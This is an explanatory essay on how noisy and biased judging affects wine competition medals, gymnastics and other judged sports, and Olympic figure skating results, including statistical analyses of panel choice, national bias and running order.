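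*Wine Competitions* (Bitter, 2017) compared medals from ten competitions with average scores from two magazines, *Wine Enthusiast* and *Wine Spectator*, as an outside measure of quality. Gold medalists did not score significantly higher than wines that had won other medals, though golds from some competitions seemed more informative than golds from others. A difference would have been hard to detect because the comparison excluded wines without a medal, which restricted the range of quality. The magazines' scores are also noisy, which would hide some of any real difference.

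Bitter also found that some competitions were much more likely than others to give gold to the same wines. Competitions with different cutoffs can award a wine different medals even when their judges give it the same score. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) lists the rules of five large international competitions. A wine with 90 points gets a gold at Mundus Vini in Germany, but a silver at the Decanter World Wine Awards in Britain.

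Another explanation is that competitions use the wrong judges. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that the results did not surprise her, because contest judges lack the training to give repeatable evaluations. The wine website Wineanorak also argues that many competitions do not have good enough judges. It points out that Master of Wine candidates have to pass a blind tasting exam, which would be impossible if experts could not tell wines apart. The exam is reasonable evidence that wine expertise exists, but someone can pass an exam of this kind by recognizing a grape or a region, which is a different skill from deciding which of two excellent wines is better.

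### How other tasters compare

Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, analyzed 15 years of results from the Australian Wine Research Institute's advanced tasting course. The 571 participants, three-quarters of them winemakers, scored wines out of 20 for overall quality. They knew the course was assessing their judging, but they didn't know which wines were duplicates.

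Gawel and Godden measured consistency in several ways, including the correlation between a taster's first and second scores, the absolute difference between them, and how often both fell in the same quality category. The correlation would be high even if every second score were two points lower than the first.

By the first measure, about two-thirds of the tasters were significantly more consistent than chance for red wines, but only half were for whites. The results were better by the other two measures, with most tasters giving duplicates similar scores and category agreement ranging from moderate to very high. Most tasters also separated the wines well, so their consistency did not come from giving every wine nearly the same score. Combining three tasters' scores made the results for reds more consistent, but the benefit for whites was less clear.

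These results are better than Hodgson's, although the two studies are hard to compare. A taster can beat chance by a statistically significant margin and still be too inconsistent to rank the best wines in a flight. Tasters on a course that assesses their performance may also concentrate harder than judges working through a long day at a competition. The advantage for reds may come from color rather than taste, as Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters used the depth of a red wine's color as a cue to its quality. Color is correlated with flavor, so the cue is often useful, but relying on it could lead a whole panel to overrate the same dark wine.

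Robert Ashton's *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) reviewed the studies in which judges had rated the same wines more than once. The average correlation between a judge's first and second ratings was about 0.5. If wine quality follows a bell curve, a judge with that correlation would put two randomly chosen wines in the right order at most 75% of the time. The true figure would be lower to the extent that the judge's consistency comes from personal taste rather than the quality of the wine.

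Ashton also compared wine judges with professionals in other fields, including medicine and auditing, and found that wine judges were less consistent when they judged the same thing twice. Some of the difference may come from range restriction, since a doctor sees both healthy and very ill patients while a wine judge may taste a flight of similar Chardonnays.

More recent data from the California State Fair are a little more encouraging. Bodington (2023) reports that correlations between pairs of judges who rated the same wines at the 2019 competition were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. The average of four such judges' ratings would have a reliability of 0.63 if the correlation were 0.3 and 0.90 if it were 0.7, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Range restriction would make both reliabilities lower for the best few wines.

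Noise limits how closely two judges can agree, so a pair whose scores correlate at 0.7 would normally need to repeat their own scores at least that consistently. The exception is when something other than the wine affects both judges, such as tasting a sweet wine just before a dry one. Unless this happened in 2019, some of that year's judges must have been more consistent than Ashton's average.

Several studies in Bodington's review found that a judge's noise changes from wine to wine, and that different judges have different amounts of noise on the same wine. The pooled figure of 3.6 points is an average, so the noise for any particular pair of wines may be larger or smaller.

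### Giving medals only for differences that a panel can detect

Most competitions add up or average the judges' scores and compare the result with a cutoff. *Wine Stars and Bars*, an article on combining wine ratings, lists several reasons why these results are unreliable. Panels are small, some judges are less consistent than others, and a judge who uses a wide range of scores has more influence than one who scores everything between 86 and 90.

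De Nicolò and Dubois propose sorting wines into classes based on how large a difference the jury can detect, instead of treating every point as a real difference in quality. They tried this on scores from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin competition in France, where juries of five judges tasted 124 dry white wines and 340 dry reds.

One method first adjusts each judge's scores so that every judge has the same average and spread, then puts all the juries' scores on a common scale. When medals went to the top 25% of white wines, these adjustments changed 8 of the 31 winners.

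The adjustment seems justified. Average scores for red wines ranged from about 81 in the strictest jury to 91 in the most generous. The competition assigned wines to juries at random, and each jury tasted at least 12, so chance differences in the wines should have moved a jury's average by only about a point. Most of the gap probably came from how strictly the juries scored. But the adjustment would also lower the scores of a jury that really did receive better wines.

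The next step is to calculate the least significant difference, the smallest gap between two wines' average scores that would be statistically significant at the 5% level:

LSD = t · √(2v / n)

In this formula, v is the variance of the noise in the jury's scores, n is the number of judges, and t is a constant close to 2. The LSD averaged about two points and ranged from 1.39 in the most precise jury to 2.72 in the least precise. A jury of five judges as noisy as those in Hodgson's study would have an LSD of about 4.5 points, which is nearly the width of a medal band in competitions with cutoffs at 80, 85 and 90.

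Finally, the method divides each wine's score by the LSD and drops the fraction. Wines with the same whole number belong to the same class and receive the same medal. This made gold medals much rarer. Giving gold to the top 5% of wines would have produced 6 golds for whites and 17 for reds, while the new classes produced 1 for whites and 6 for reds. The total number of medals stayed the same because the wines that lost a gold received a silver, and some silvers became bronzes.

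This is a sensible response to noisy judging, since it avoids treating half a point as evidence that one wine is better. But it does not fully solve the problem. De Nicolò and Dubois give 91 and 89.5 as an example of two scores that are not significantly different when the LSD is 2. Dividing each by 2 and dropping the fractions gives 45 and 44, so the two wines end up in different classes and one could get a better medal than the other.

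The width of the classes also depends on how many medals the organizer wants to give. De Nicolò and Dubois set the width at 1.65 points to award medals to exactly 31 white wines, which is less than the 1.94 points an average jury needed to detect a difference. They acknowledge that the significance test is also lenient. If a jury had 12 equally good wines, on average about three of the 66 pairs would still differ by more than the LSD.

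A better formula for the classes could reduce these problems but not remove them. With an LSD of 2, a jury can't distinguish a wine at 92 from one at 90.5, or the wine at 90.5 from one at 89, but it can distinguish the wine at 92 from the one at 89. Any division into separate classes must either put the wines at 92 and 89 in the same class or separate two wines that the jury can't tell apart. An organizer can choose where to place the cutoff, for example at a large gap in the scores, but some medals will still depend on differences too small for the jury to detect.

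## How judging noise changes with quality in gymnastics and other sports

Hodgson's figure of 3.6 points is an average over good and bad wines, so it can't show whether judges become more or less precise as quality rises. Judged sports offer better evidence because several judges mark each routine separately, and we can estimate the noise at each level of performance from the spread of their marks.

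### Scoring by deduction

A gymnast's score has two main parts. The difficulty score adds up the values of the hardest moves in the routine. The execution score starts at 10, and judges take off points for faults such as bent legs or a fall, using deductions defined in a rulebook called the Code of Points. World Gymnastics' *Scoring* (2025), part of the international federation's rules for aerobic gymnastics, uses the term "negative judging" for this method.

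At the 2023 World Championships, seven judges marked execution on each apparatus. The organizers dropped the two highest and two lowest marks and averaged the other three. If the judges gave 8.2, 8.4, 8.5, 8.5, 8.6, 8.7 and 9.1, the execution score would be 8.53. The score would be the same if the judge who gave 9.1 had given 8.8.

### How researchers measured the noise

Heiniger and Mercier analyzed marks from 21 international competitions held from 2013 through the 2016 Rio Olympics. The data had 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances in artistic gymnastics, which includes vault, balance beam and pommel horse. About 40,000 more marks came from four other disciplines, such as trampoline and rhythmic gymnastics.

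Nobody knows the true quality of a routine, so Heiniger and Mercier used the panel's median mark as a reference score. They treated the difference between a judge's mark and the median as that judge's error. They then calculated the standard deviation of these errors at each reference score and fitted a curve:

noise(c) = α + β · e^(γc)

Here c is the reference score, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data for each apparatus. A minimum of 0.05 keeps the curve from reaching zero. For artistic gymnastics as a whole, the curve typically differed from the measured noise by only 0.015 points, while the smallest deduction a judge can make is 0.1. The measured noise includes differences in strictness between judges and momentary mistakes, so it isn't directly comparable with the noise from repeat wine tastings.

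Dividing a judge's error by the noise expected at that score gives a marking score:

marking score = (judge's mark − c) / noise(c)

Dividing each error by the expected noise makes errors on different apparatus comparable. Mercier told Olympics.com that an error of 0.3 or 0.4 is normal for a pommel horse routine worth 7.5, but that giving a vault 9.5 instead of 9.1 is "an outrageous difference". If the expected noise were 0.3 for the pommel horse routine and 0.1 for the vault, an error of 0.3 would become a scaled error of 1 on pommel horse and 3 on vault. A judge's overall marking score is the square root of the average squared scaled error across all routines. It is 0 for a judge who always matches the median and about 1 for an average judge.

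### Why judges agree more about the best routines

Judging noise fell as the reference score rose on every apparatus in artistic gymnastics. Heiniger and Mercier attribute this to nearly perfect routines having few faults, which gives judges few chances to miss one or disagree about how serious it is.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose each fault carries a 0.1-point deduction and each judge has an independent 50% chance of noticing it. The judges' marks would have a standard deviation of 0.2 points for a routine with 16 faults and 0.1 points for a routine with four, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of faults.

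Gymnastics officials already allow larger scoring differences at lower scores. In aerobic gymnastics, the international federation, long known as FIG, allows judges to differ by 0.3 points when the score is at least 8 and by 0.6 when it is below 6. For acrobatic gymnastics, León-Prados and Ramos, in *An Efficient Method to Evaluate and Enhance Sport Judges' Performance During Competition*, list allowed deviations from an expert score that widen from 0.1 near the top of the scale to 1.0 below 5.

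The maximum mark of 10 could also create some agreement artificially. If a panel's median is 9.9, at least half of its marks must lie between 9.9 and 10. This limit probably explains little of the pattern in artistic gymnastics, because the data contained no marks close to 10 and the noise was already falling at much lower scores.

### Why less noise does not settle the ranking

Vault judges are among the most accurate in artistic gymnastics. Heiniger and Mercier point out that this doesn't make vaulters easier to rank, since many perform the same vaults about equally well. Each vault has a fixed difficulty value, so only execution can separate two gymnasts who perform the same one.

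The chance of ranking two gymnasts correctly depends on the size of the judging noise relative to the gap in quality. Suppose one judge's noise is 0.1 points on vault and 0.3 on pommel horse. By Thurstone's formula, the judge would correctly order two vaults whose true quality differs by 0.05 points 64% of the time. The same judge would correctly order two pommel horse routines 0.4 points apart 83% of the time, despite three times as much noise.

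The same thing can happen on a single apparatus when the field gets stronger. In the model where judges notice half the faults, a single judge comparing a routine that has 12 faults with one that has 16 would favor the cleaner routine 77% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. If both gymnasts improve until they make a quarter as many faults, three and four, the noise halves but the gap shrinks to a quarter, so the judge's success rate falls to 64%.

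Lower noise helps if the gap between two routines stays the same. The judge would be right only 57% of the time when comparing 15 faults with 16, so a one-fault difference is easier to detect between clean routines than messy ones.

### Rating judges by the order they produce

A gymnastics federation might rate its judges by how well they rank the gymnasts, since the ranking decides who wins medals. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) used to do this as part of its Judge Evaluation Program, a system for monitoring judges during and after competitions. Heiniger and Mercier tested the idea on the men's floor final at the 2016 Rio Olympics.

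They calculated a reference score for each of the eight finalists from seven judges' marks. They then simulated 1,000 judges by drawing a mark for each finalist from a bell curve centered on the reference score, with the usual noise for a score at that level. The simulated judges were all equally skilled, so any differences between their rankings came from luck.

Heiniger and Mercier rated these rankings in three ways. The simplest, based on Kendall's tau, penalizes a judge equally for swapping two gymnasts who are 0.1 points apart and two who are a full point apart. Weighting each swap by the gap in points makes the penalties fairer, but the resulting ratings largely repeat what the marking score already measures.

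Giving extra weight to mistakes near the gold medal weakened that relationship. A judge with accurate marks could be rated poorly for one small error near the top of the ranking, while an erratic judge could be rated well by happening to get the podium right.

Eight routines are too few to rate a judge fairly by marking score. An average judge's marking score over eight routines would fall between about 0.5 and 1.5 in 95% of cases. Over 500 routines, the range would narrow to between 0.94 and 1.06. Heiniger and Mercier therefore recommend following judges over the long term. Many judges in the program have marked hundreds of performances.

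FIG had another objection to rating judges by how well they order the gymnasts. It insists that a judge who ranks everyone correctly but always marks too generously is not applying the Code of Points. Such a judge also contributes less to the ranking, because a panel that drops its highest and lowest marks will often drop the generous judge's, leaving fewer independent marks for ranking the gymnasts.

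FIG stopped using ranking scores, though its rules for 2025 to 2028 still refer to the evaluation program. León-Prados and Ramos, however, rated acrobatic judges partly on the rankings their scores produced, but only in sessions with at least six competitors. They too found that small changes in scoring accuracy greatly changed the ranking when routines were at a similar level.

### Eight sports and the dressage exception

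In a second study, Heiniger and Mercier applied the method to more than 700,000 marks from eight sports: artistic swimming, diving, dressage, figure skating, aerial skiing, snowboarding, gymnastics and ski jumping. In every sport except dressage, judges disagreed most about mediocre performances and less as performances approached perfection.

In diving and snowboarding, judges also agreed about the very worst performances, much as Hodgson's wine judges were consistent about wines they rejected. When a snowboarder falls early in a run, every judge gives a low mark. Gymnasts and artistic swimmers rarely score in the lower half of the scale, so we can't tell from their scores whether judges in those sports would also agree about very bad performances.

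Aerial skiing shows both patterns. Its judges give separate marks for air, form and landing. Skiers often fall when they land, so landing marks cover the whole scale, and judges agree most closely at the top and bottom. Judges rarely give low marks for air and form, and the noise in those marks follows a curve like the one in gymnastics. Noise at the bottom of the scale may therefore differ between sports mostly because athletes fail completely more often in some sports than in others.

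In dressage, riders guide horses through movements such as pirouettes, and judges mark how well the horse performs them. Judges agreed most about average performances and disagreed more about worse ones and, unlike judges in the other sports, about better ones too. Heiniger and Mercier found this at every level of competition in their data and at every judging position around the arena, so a poor view from one position does not explain it.

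They think the simplest explanation is that dressage judges disagree about what a good performance is. Global Dressage Analytics, a company that studies dressage scores, found the same pattern for individual movements. Judges did not agree on what a pirouette worth 9.0 looks like, and these disagreements add up over a whole test. After seeing the results, the international equestrian federation considered new guidelines, a more precise code of points and more training for judges.

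Fault counting probably explains some of the difference between dressage and gymnastics. A perfect gymnastics routine has no faults, and judges can agree fairly easily when they see none. A dressage judge choosing between 8 and 9 has to decide how much better than good a movement was. Essay judges face a similar problem, because an essay can have no errors and still be dull.

But subjectivity alone doesn't explain the dressage result, because artistry judges in acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics also agreed more about better performances. Their pattern was almost the same as that of execution judges, which surprised Heiniger and Mercier. Perhaps these artistry judges had learned a common idea of good artistry and dressage judges had not. A stricter code might produce the same agreement in dressage, but it would improve validity only if it rewarded the right qualities.

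### Errors that a median cannot reveal

All these results measure how far judges' marks are from their panel's median, so they measure consensus. The median includes the judge's own mark, which makes the noise look smaller than it is, but only by about 4% with seven independent judges.

Shared error is a bigger problem. If all seven judges miss the same bent knee, the median score is wrong too, and the method records no error for anyone. If one judge notices it and deducts points, that judge gets a worse marking score than the six who missed it. Heiniger and Mercier acknowledge that a judge with a bad score for one event may have been right and the rest of the panel wrong.

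Judges may miss many of the errors in a routine. In *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics* (di Cagno, 2014), 30 judges watched videos of two routines by the Greek national team, each performed by five gymnasts. Ten of the judges were international, ten were national and ten were novices. The international judges found the most faults, but even the best of them reported only about 40% of the true errors.

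Judges may notice a higher proportion of faults when watching a single gymnast, since a judge watching a group has to follow five people at once. Heiniger and Mercier also found that group routines in rhythmic gymnastics were harder to judge than individual ones. Still, a panel can agree closely while missing most of the faults. Suppose a routine has 16 faults worth 0.1 points each, so it deserves 8.4, and each judge independently notices 40% of them. The marks would average 9.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The judges would appear to agree well, even though most of their marks were about a point too high.

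If judges missed 60% of every gymnast's faults, the gymnasts' average scores would stay in the same order, but the gaps between them would shrink to 40% of their true size, so noise would reverse the order more often. The result would be less fair if some kinds of fault were harder to see than others, because gymnasts who made mostly those faults would gain an advantage.

Video reviews can catch some shared errors, and FIG's technical committees use them to calculate more accurate scores after competitions. But Heiniger and Mercier found that the committees followed different procedures. Between two and seven people reviewed each performance, and some committees averaged the marks while others agreed on a score by discussion. Reviewers might also know the original marks or be friends with the judges they were evaluating, which would make their scores less useful as a check on those judges.

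### Whether some judges are better than others

FIG tried to guard against bad panels by adding two reference judges. It picked these two itself, but drew the regular judges at random from accredited judges nominated by national federations. If the reference judges agreed with each other but differed enough from the panel, the final execution score became the average of the panel's score and theirs, which gave two people as much influence as the whole panel.

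Heiniger and Mercier compared the marking scores of reference judges and regular judges and found no significant difference in artistic gymnastics. In the other disciplines that used reference judges, they were no better than regular judges or were worse. Heiniger and Mercier recommended keeping the extra judges, because larger panels are more reliable, but giving them no extra power. The comparison gave FIG no reason to trust two hand-picked judges more than a panel of five. However, it can't rule out that reference judges were sometimes right when the regular judges shared an error, because the median would then have counted against the reference judges.

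Individual gymnastics judges differed significantly in accuracy. Such differences are easier to detect than among Hodgson's wine judges because the gymnastics data contain far more marks from many of the judges.

Female judges' marking scores in artistic gymnastics were about 15% better than male judges'. Women mostly judge women's apparatus alongside other women, so part of the difference could reflect closer agreement among them rather than greater accuracy. Male judges also have to learn six apparatus instead of four and receive less training. In trampoline, where men and women receive the same training and sit on the same panels, women were still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

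Feedback might improve judging too. At two European acrobatic events in 2021, León-Prados and Ramos sent judges daily reports that compared their marks with those of senior officials. Agreement with the officials' ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82, compared with 0.80 at similar events in 2019 without the reports. The events were two years apart, so the feedback may not have caused the small improvement. León-Prados and Ramos acknowledge that the officials' scores could be wrong, in which case judges who learned to match them would become less accurate.

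### Computer-assisted judging

Cameras can measure a gymnast's position even when every judge on the panel has missed a fault. The federation has been developing a Judging Support System with the Japanese technology company Fujitsu since 2017. Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article based on an interview in The Athletic, reports that four to eight cameras film each apparatus. AI software locates the gymnast's joints, builds a three-dimensional model and measures the angles between body parts.

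The federation first tried the system at the 2019 World Championships. At the 2026 championships in Rotterdam, judges could use its analysis on all ten apparatus for the first time, though people still decided the final marks. The federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, hopes to use it at the 2028 Olympics and eventually wants to automate scoring completely, leaving judges only the disputed cases.

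The system can affect difficulty scores as well as execution scores. Before the 2025 championships in Jakarta, FIG announced in a newsletter that it planned to expand the system's use to support the difficulty judges. These judges decide, for example, whether a gymnast stayed straight enough to earn credit for a layout or bent at the hips and performed an easier pike.

Decisions of this kind caused complaints in Rotterdam. In *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), the gymnastics coach Rick McCharles, who supports the experiment, writes that judges downgraded some body positions that other judges had accepted only weeks earlier. He assumed the software was responsible and called the change unfair. *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position* (2026), a post on the same website, gives the examples of Ellie Black and Carlos Yulo, who had expected credit for their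 usual vaults.

These accounts don't show that the software measured anything incorrectly. Human judges may have been too lenient before, and the system may have led them to apply the rule as written. But a rule that seemed reasonable when judges applied it by eye may be too strict when a computer measures the position exactly. Officials still have to decide how much knee bend to allow. The post raises the question of whether the federation should change how much of the flight a gymnast must spend in the required position, since everyone has to bend their knees to land.

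The software can also make its own errors. McCharles reports in *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) that the 2026 version cannot analyze curved body lines. If it misread an arched back, it could penalize every gymnast with that style in the same way, and judges who deferred to it would all repeat the mistake. McCharles also reports that Hardy Fink, a veteran judging expert who attended the championships, sent the federation a long list of concerns and possible improvements.

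Researchers could measure the system's effect by having similar panels mark the same recorded routines with and without it, then comparing both sets of marks with a careful frame-by-frame review. The comparison could show whether the system helps judges find faults they would otherwise miss or mainly makes them agree with one another.

The federation is also collecting more detailed records of human judging. At a rhythmic gymnastics World Cup in Sofia in March 2026, it first used a Seiko system that displays each judge's marks in real time, according to FrancsJeux's *A system tested for greater transparency in grades* (2026). Sportsgrooveplus' *World Gymnastics introduces real-time scoring* (2026) reports that the display includes the timing and details of each deduction. Researchers could use such records to check whether two judges who gave the same mark had noticed the same faults. The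 records would be less useful if judges could see the display while marking, since earlier research cited by Heiniger and Mercier found that gymnastics judges who can see their colleagues' marks adjust their own toward them.

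## How panel choice, running order and nationality affect close results

A competition normally produces one ranking from one panel, so nobody finds out who would have won with different judges. Figure skating was an exception for several years, when a computer randomly chose which judges' marks would count. The records included the marks it left out, so a statistician could work out the ranking that every other choice of judges would have produced.

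### One short program, 220 possible panels

The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, introduced the random draw after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. At major championships in 2006, twelve judges marked each program and the computer picked nine of the judges. For each part of the score, the system then dropped the highest and lowest of the nine marks and averaged the other seven. There are 220 ways to choose nine judges from twelve.

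John Emerson, a statistician at Yale University, calculated the results that all 220 possible judging panels would have produced for the women's short program at the 2006 European Figure Skating Championships. Only 50, or 23%, gave the order the ISU recorded, according to Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*.

| Skater | Recorded score | Lead over the next skater |
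|---|---|---|
| Irina Slutskaya | 66.43 | 5.55 |
| Elena Sokolova | 60.88 | 0.01 |
| Sarah Meier | 60.87 | 0.68 |
| Elena Gedevanishvili | 60.19 | 0.15 |
| Carolina Kostner | 60.04 | – |

Slutskaya came first with every panel, but the order of the four skaters behind her depended on which panel was drawn. More than half of the panels would have placed Meier lower than third, and more than half would have moved Gedevanishvili up from fourth to second or third.

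The skating was the same in all 220 cases, so the draw alone caused these changes. Slutskaya's lead was far larger than any difference the choice of judges could make, but the next four skaters were within 0.84 points of one another, so a slightly generous or strict judge was enough to reorder them.

Emerson's count probably understates how much the result depended on the judges, because any two of the 220 panels shared at least six judges. If judges' errors are independent, and ignoring the dropped marks, choosing nine judges from these twelve changes the average score only half as much as choosing nine new judges from a large pool. An order that stayed the same across all 220 panels could still have changed with a completely different panel.

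Emerson wanted the ISU to count all twelve judges' marks. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites another of Emerson's examples, from the pairs event at the 2006 World Championships, where the silver and bronze medalists would have changed places without the lottery that decided which judges' marks counted. The ISU accepted the added noise in the hope of reducing bias, because judges who conspired to fix a result could not be sure that enough of their marks would count.

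### How judges can agree on the field and split over the gold

At the 2002 Olympics, nine judges each ranked the 23 women in the free skate. The correlation between a judge's ranking and the final order ranged from 0.876 to 0.993 and was above 0.92 for eight of the nine. Eight judges ranked the same skater last.

The same judges disagreed over who should be first. Five chose Sarah Hughes, who won the gold medal, and four chose Slutskaya. Two judges placed Hughes fourth. The ranking from one of those two had a correlation of 0.970 with the final order of the whole field, but −0.4 with the order of the top four.

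The correlations are high mostly because the judges separate strong entries from weak ones, as with the six invented answers earlier. A judge who swapped first and second place but otherwise matched the final order would still have a correlation of 0.999. High overall agreement is good evidence that the judges were not ranking at random, but it provides almost no information about whether the right skater won.

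### The 2002 pairs scandal

One vote also decided the pairs event at those Games. *French Judge Admits Favoring Russian Figure Skaters in Winter Olympics* (Trevino, 2022) reports that judges from Russia, China, Poland, Ukraine and France placed a Russian pair first, while judges from the United States, Canada, Germany and Japan preferred a Canadian pair, who had skated an easier program without mistakes.

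The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, soon said that the French federation had pressured her to support the Russians in exchange for help for a French ice dance couple. She later withdrew the statement. The Canadians also received gold medals.

Le Gougne's ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the final order, the highest on the panel, and differed from it only in the order of the eighth and ninth pairs. A federation that used this measure to look for bad judges would have rated her the best on the panel. Her agreement about first place was guaranteed, because the other eight judges had split four to four and whichever pair she preferred would have won.

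Linacre (2002), in *Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating*, looked at how each judge's marks deviated from what the rest of the marks would predict. The deviations of the Russian, Ukrainian, French and Polish judges were much more alike than independent judging should produce. Linacre notes that this cannot prove collusion, because judges who sincerely liked the same style of skating might also have deviated in similar ways.

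### Nationality and traded votes

Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, avoided some of this difficulty by comparing the same skaters' scores at events where the panel included a judge from their own country and at events where it did not. If a skater performed equally well both times, any difference in the scores came from the panel.

In data from before the scandal, skaters with a compatriot on the panel received higher marks from both that judge and the other judges. The compatriot's boost was about three times as large as the average boost from each other judge, but the other judges outnumbered the compatriot and together supplied 70 to 75% of the total advantage. Zitzewitz thinks vote trading may explain this, since a judge can offer to support another judge's skater in return for support for their own.

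This result is a problem for any system that checks for bias by comparing each judge's marks with the panel's average. If a compatriot judge persuades the others to mark a skater generously, the skater gains more than from the compatriot's mark alone, but the compatriot looks less biased because the average has also risen.

The ISU first responded to the scandal by no longer revealing which judge gave which mark, so that a judge who had promised a vote could secretly break the promise. The American skating federation objected that secrecy would also protect biased judges from the public. After the change, the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20%. The increase was not statistically significant, so secrecy may have made no difference. But panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have reduced the advantage. There was no sign that secrecy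 had worked, and the ISU abandoned it before the 2016–17 season.

The second reform was a points system similar to the one in gymnastics. Each jump, spin or lift has a base value for difficulty, and judges grade how well the skater performs it. They also mark broader qualities such as composition. Across 15,159 performances under this system, skaters scored about 0.6 points higher when a compatriot was on the panel (plausible range about 0.2 to 1.1). That is nearly the gap between second and fourth place in the short program that Emerson studied.

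Zitzewitz found no such effect on base values or on deductions for obvious faults such as falls, where judges have little discretion. This makes it unlikely that skaters performed better when a compatriot was judging. The effect was largest in ice dance, which has fewer jumps and depends more on subjective marks.

After the ISU restored the judges' names, analysts could measure the preference directly. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* put the average home-country advantage at 3.4 points across more than 1,600 performances. In a simple average of nine judges, an extra 3.4 points from one judge adds about 0.4 to the final score. KFGO reported that Sportico, a sports business site, found a similar pattern at the 2026 Olympics, where judges gave their compatriots 1.93 extra points in short programs and 3.34 in long ones.

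Some of this favoritism may be sincere. BuzzFeed suggested that judges might prefer a regional style of skating without realizing that their marks favor one country. *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) also considers the shared national background of judges and athletes as a cause. A sincere preference has the same effect on the medals as a dishonest one, but threatening to punish judges is less likely to remove it.

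The way a sport selects its judges can increase or reduce national bias. In Zitzewitz's earlier work, national skating federations tended to choose the judges who had shown the most national bias, while the central body that chose ski jumping judges tended to pick those who had shown the least.

### The 2026 ice dance result

At the 2026 Winter Olympics, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States in ice dance by 225.82 points to 224.39, according to NBC Olympics. The French judge had favored the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance, the second of the event's two segments. AP wrote that the Americans would have won gold without her score. The International Skating Union replied that a range of scores is normal and that it had full confidence in the judging.

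ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) lists every mark from the free dance, and a second ISU sheet with the same title covers the first segment, the rhythm dance. The sheets number the judges instead of naming them, but a fan's analysis in *2026 Olympics* (2026), a discussion on the skating forum Golden Skate, gives the French judge's totals. These match judge 1's totals in the free dance and judge 5's in the rhythm dance.

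The table shows what happens if some judges' marks are left out and the highest and lowest remaining marks for each item are then dropped, as usual.

| Marks left out | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | 1.43 |
| French judge, free dance only | France | about 0.4 |
| French judge, both segments | United States | about 0.5 |
| French judge, both segments, and American judge, free dance | France | about 0.3 |

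AP's statement is therefore correct only if the French judge's marks are removed from both segments. Her preference in the free dance alone was not enough to decide the gold medal.

Dropping the highest and lowest marks did not remove the French judge's influence, because many of her marks were high or low but not the highest or lowest. For one choreographed sequence in the rhythm dance, seven judges gave the Americans a 5, she gave a 4 and another judge gave a 3. The rule dropped the 3 and one of the 5s, so her 4 counted. Without her, every mark that counted would have been a 5, and the Americans would have gained 0.21 points. Each couple received marks for 20 items over the two segments, so small differences like this could add up to more than the final margin.

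The last row of the table weakens the claim that one judge decided the result. The American judge preferred the Americans by about four points in the free dance, and leaving out both the American and French judges returns the gold to France. But according to the forum discussion, no American judged the rhythm dance. If so, only the French couple had a compatriot on both panels.

Five of the nine free dance judges had the Americans ahead (Daily Herald, 2026), although one did so by only 0.03 points. The Americans would have won that segment under the majority rule that skating used in 2002. They lost it under the points system because the four judges who preferred the French couple did so by about four points on average, while the other five preferred the Americans by about two. A majority rule limits the influence of one extreme judge but lets any five of the nine decide the result, whereas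 averaging reduces the control of a bare majority but gives an extreme judge more influence.

The result would have been uncertain even with no national bias. In the free dance, the nine judges favored the French couple by an average of only 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across judges. If judges' errors were independent, it would take more than 100 judges to distinguish a lead of that size from luck.

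NBC Olympics reports that a review lowered the level of one American element in the rhythm dance. One level of that element is worth 0.75 points in base value, more than France's winning margin of 0.46 in the segment.

Cizeron had lost a similarly disputed contest in 2018, when he and a different partner missed the Olympic title by 0.79 points to a Canadian couple. BuzzFeed noted that the president of Canada's skating federation had judged both segments.

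### Reputation and running order

National bias affects some judges more than others, so it leaves traces in the score sheets. A skater's reputation can influence the whole panel, which is harder to detect from the scores. In *A Reputation Bias in Figure Skating Judging* (Findlay and Ste-Marie, 2004), judges marked skaters whom some of them knew and others did not. The judges who knew a skater ranked that skater higher and gave higher marks for technical merit. At the Olympics, every judge knows the favorites, so some of the very high agreement in 2002 could have come from shared expectations rather than from the skating.

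Reputation is hard to study at real events because famous skaters usually are better. Running order is easier to study because many competitions draw lots for it. In *Save the Last Dance for Me* (2005), the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that later performers received higher scores in the Eurovision Song Contest and at the World and European figure skating championships. This happened whether Eurovision juries scored each song immediately or waited until the end, so fading memories of the early songs can't be the whole explanation. Zitzewitz cites a 2006 study in which Bruine de Bruin found that skaters randomly assigned to start later scored higher.

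This evidence depends on the random draw. At the 2017 World Championships, the weaker half of the field skated first, so later skaters would have scored higher even with perfect judges. *Skating around the Figures*, a student project by Pilson, Pascale and colleagues, modeled the marks from the women's free skate at that event and found no significant effect of starting order. One event has too few skaters to rule out a modest effect, and skaters drew lots for their order only within each half.

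The Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels offers a better test of whether running order affects results. Twelve finalists play over six evenings in an order decided by a draw. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, found that pianists who played early in the week tended to rank lower than those who played near the end. One possible reason is that every finalist performs the same new concerto, which the jury gets to know better as the week goes on. Juries may also avoid giving their highest marks early in case someone better is still to come.

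Ginsburgh and van Ours then looked at the pianists' later careers and found that higher-ranked finalists were more successful. Because the draw had changed some pianists' ranks without changing their talent, they could separate the effect of rank from that of ability, and they found that a higher rank itself led to more success. Drawing an early slot could therefore harm a pianist's career, even if the jury could barely tell the finalists apart.

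Drawing lots for the running order is fair in that every pianist has the same chance of a bad slot. It does not make the final ranking accurate, because the order drawn still favors some finalists over others.

### What a larger panel can fix

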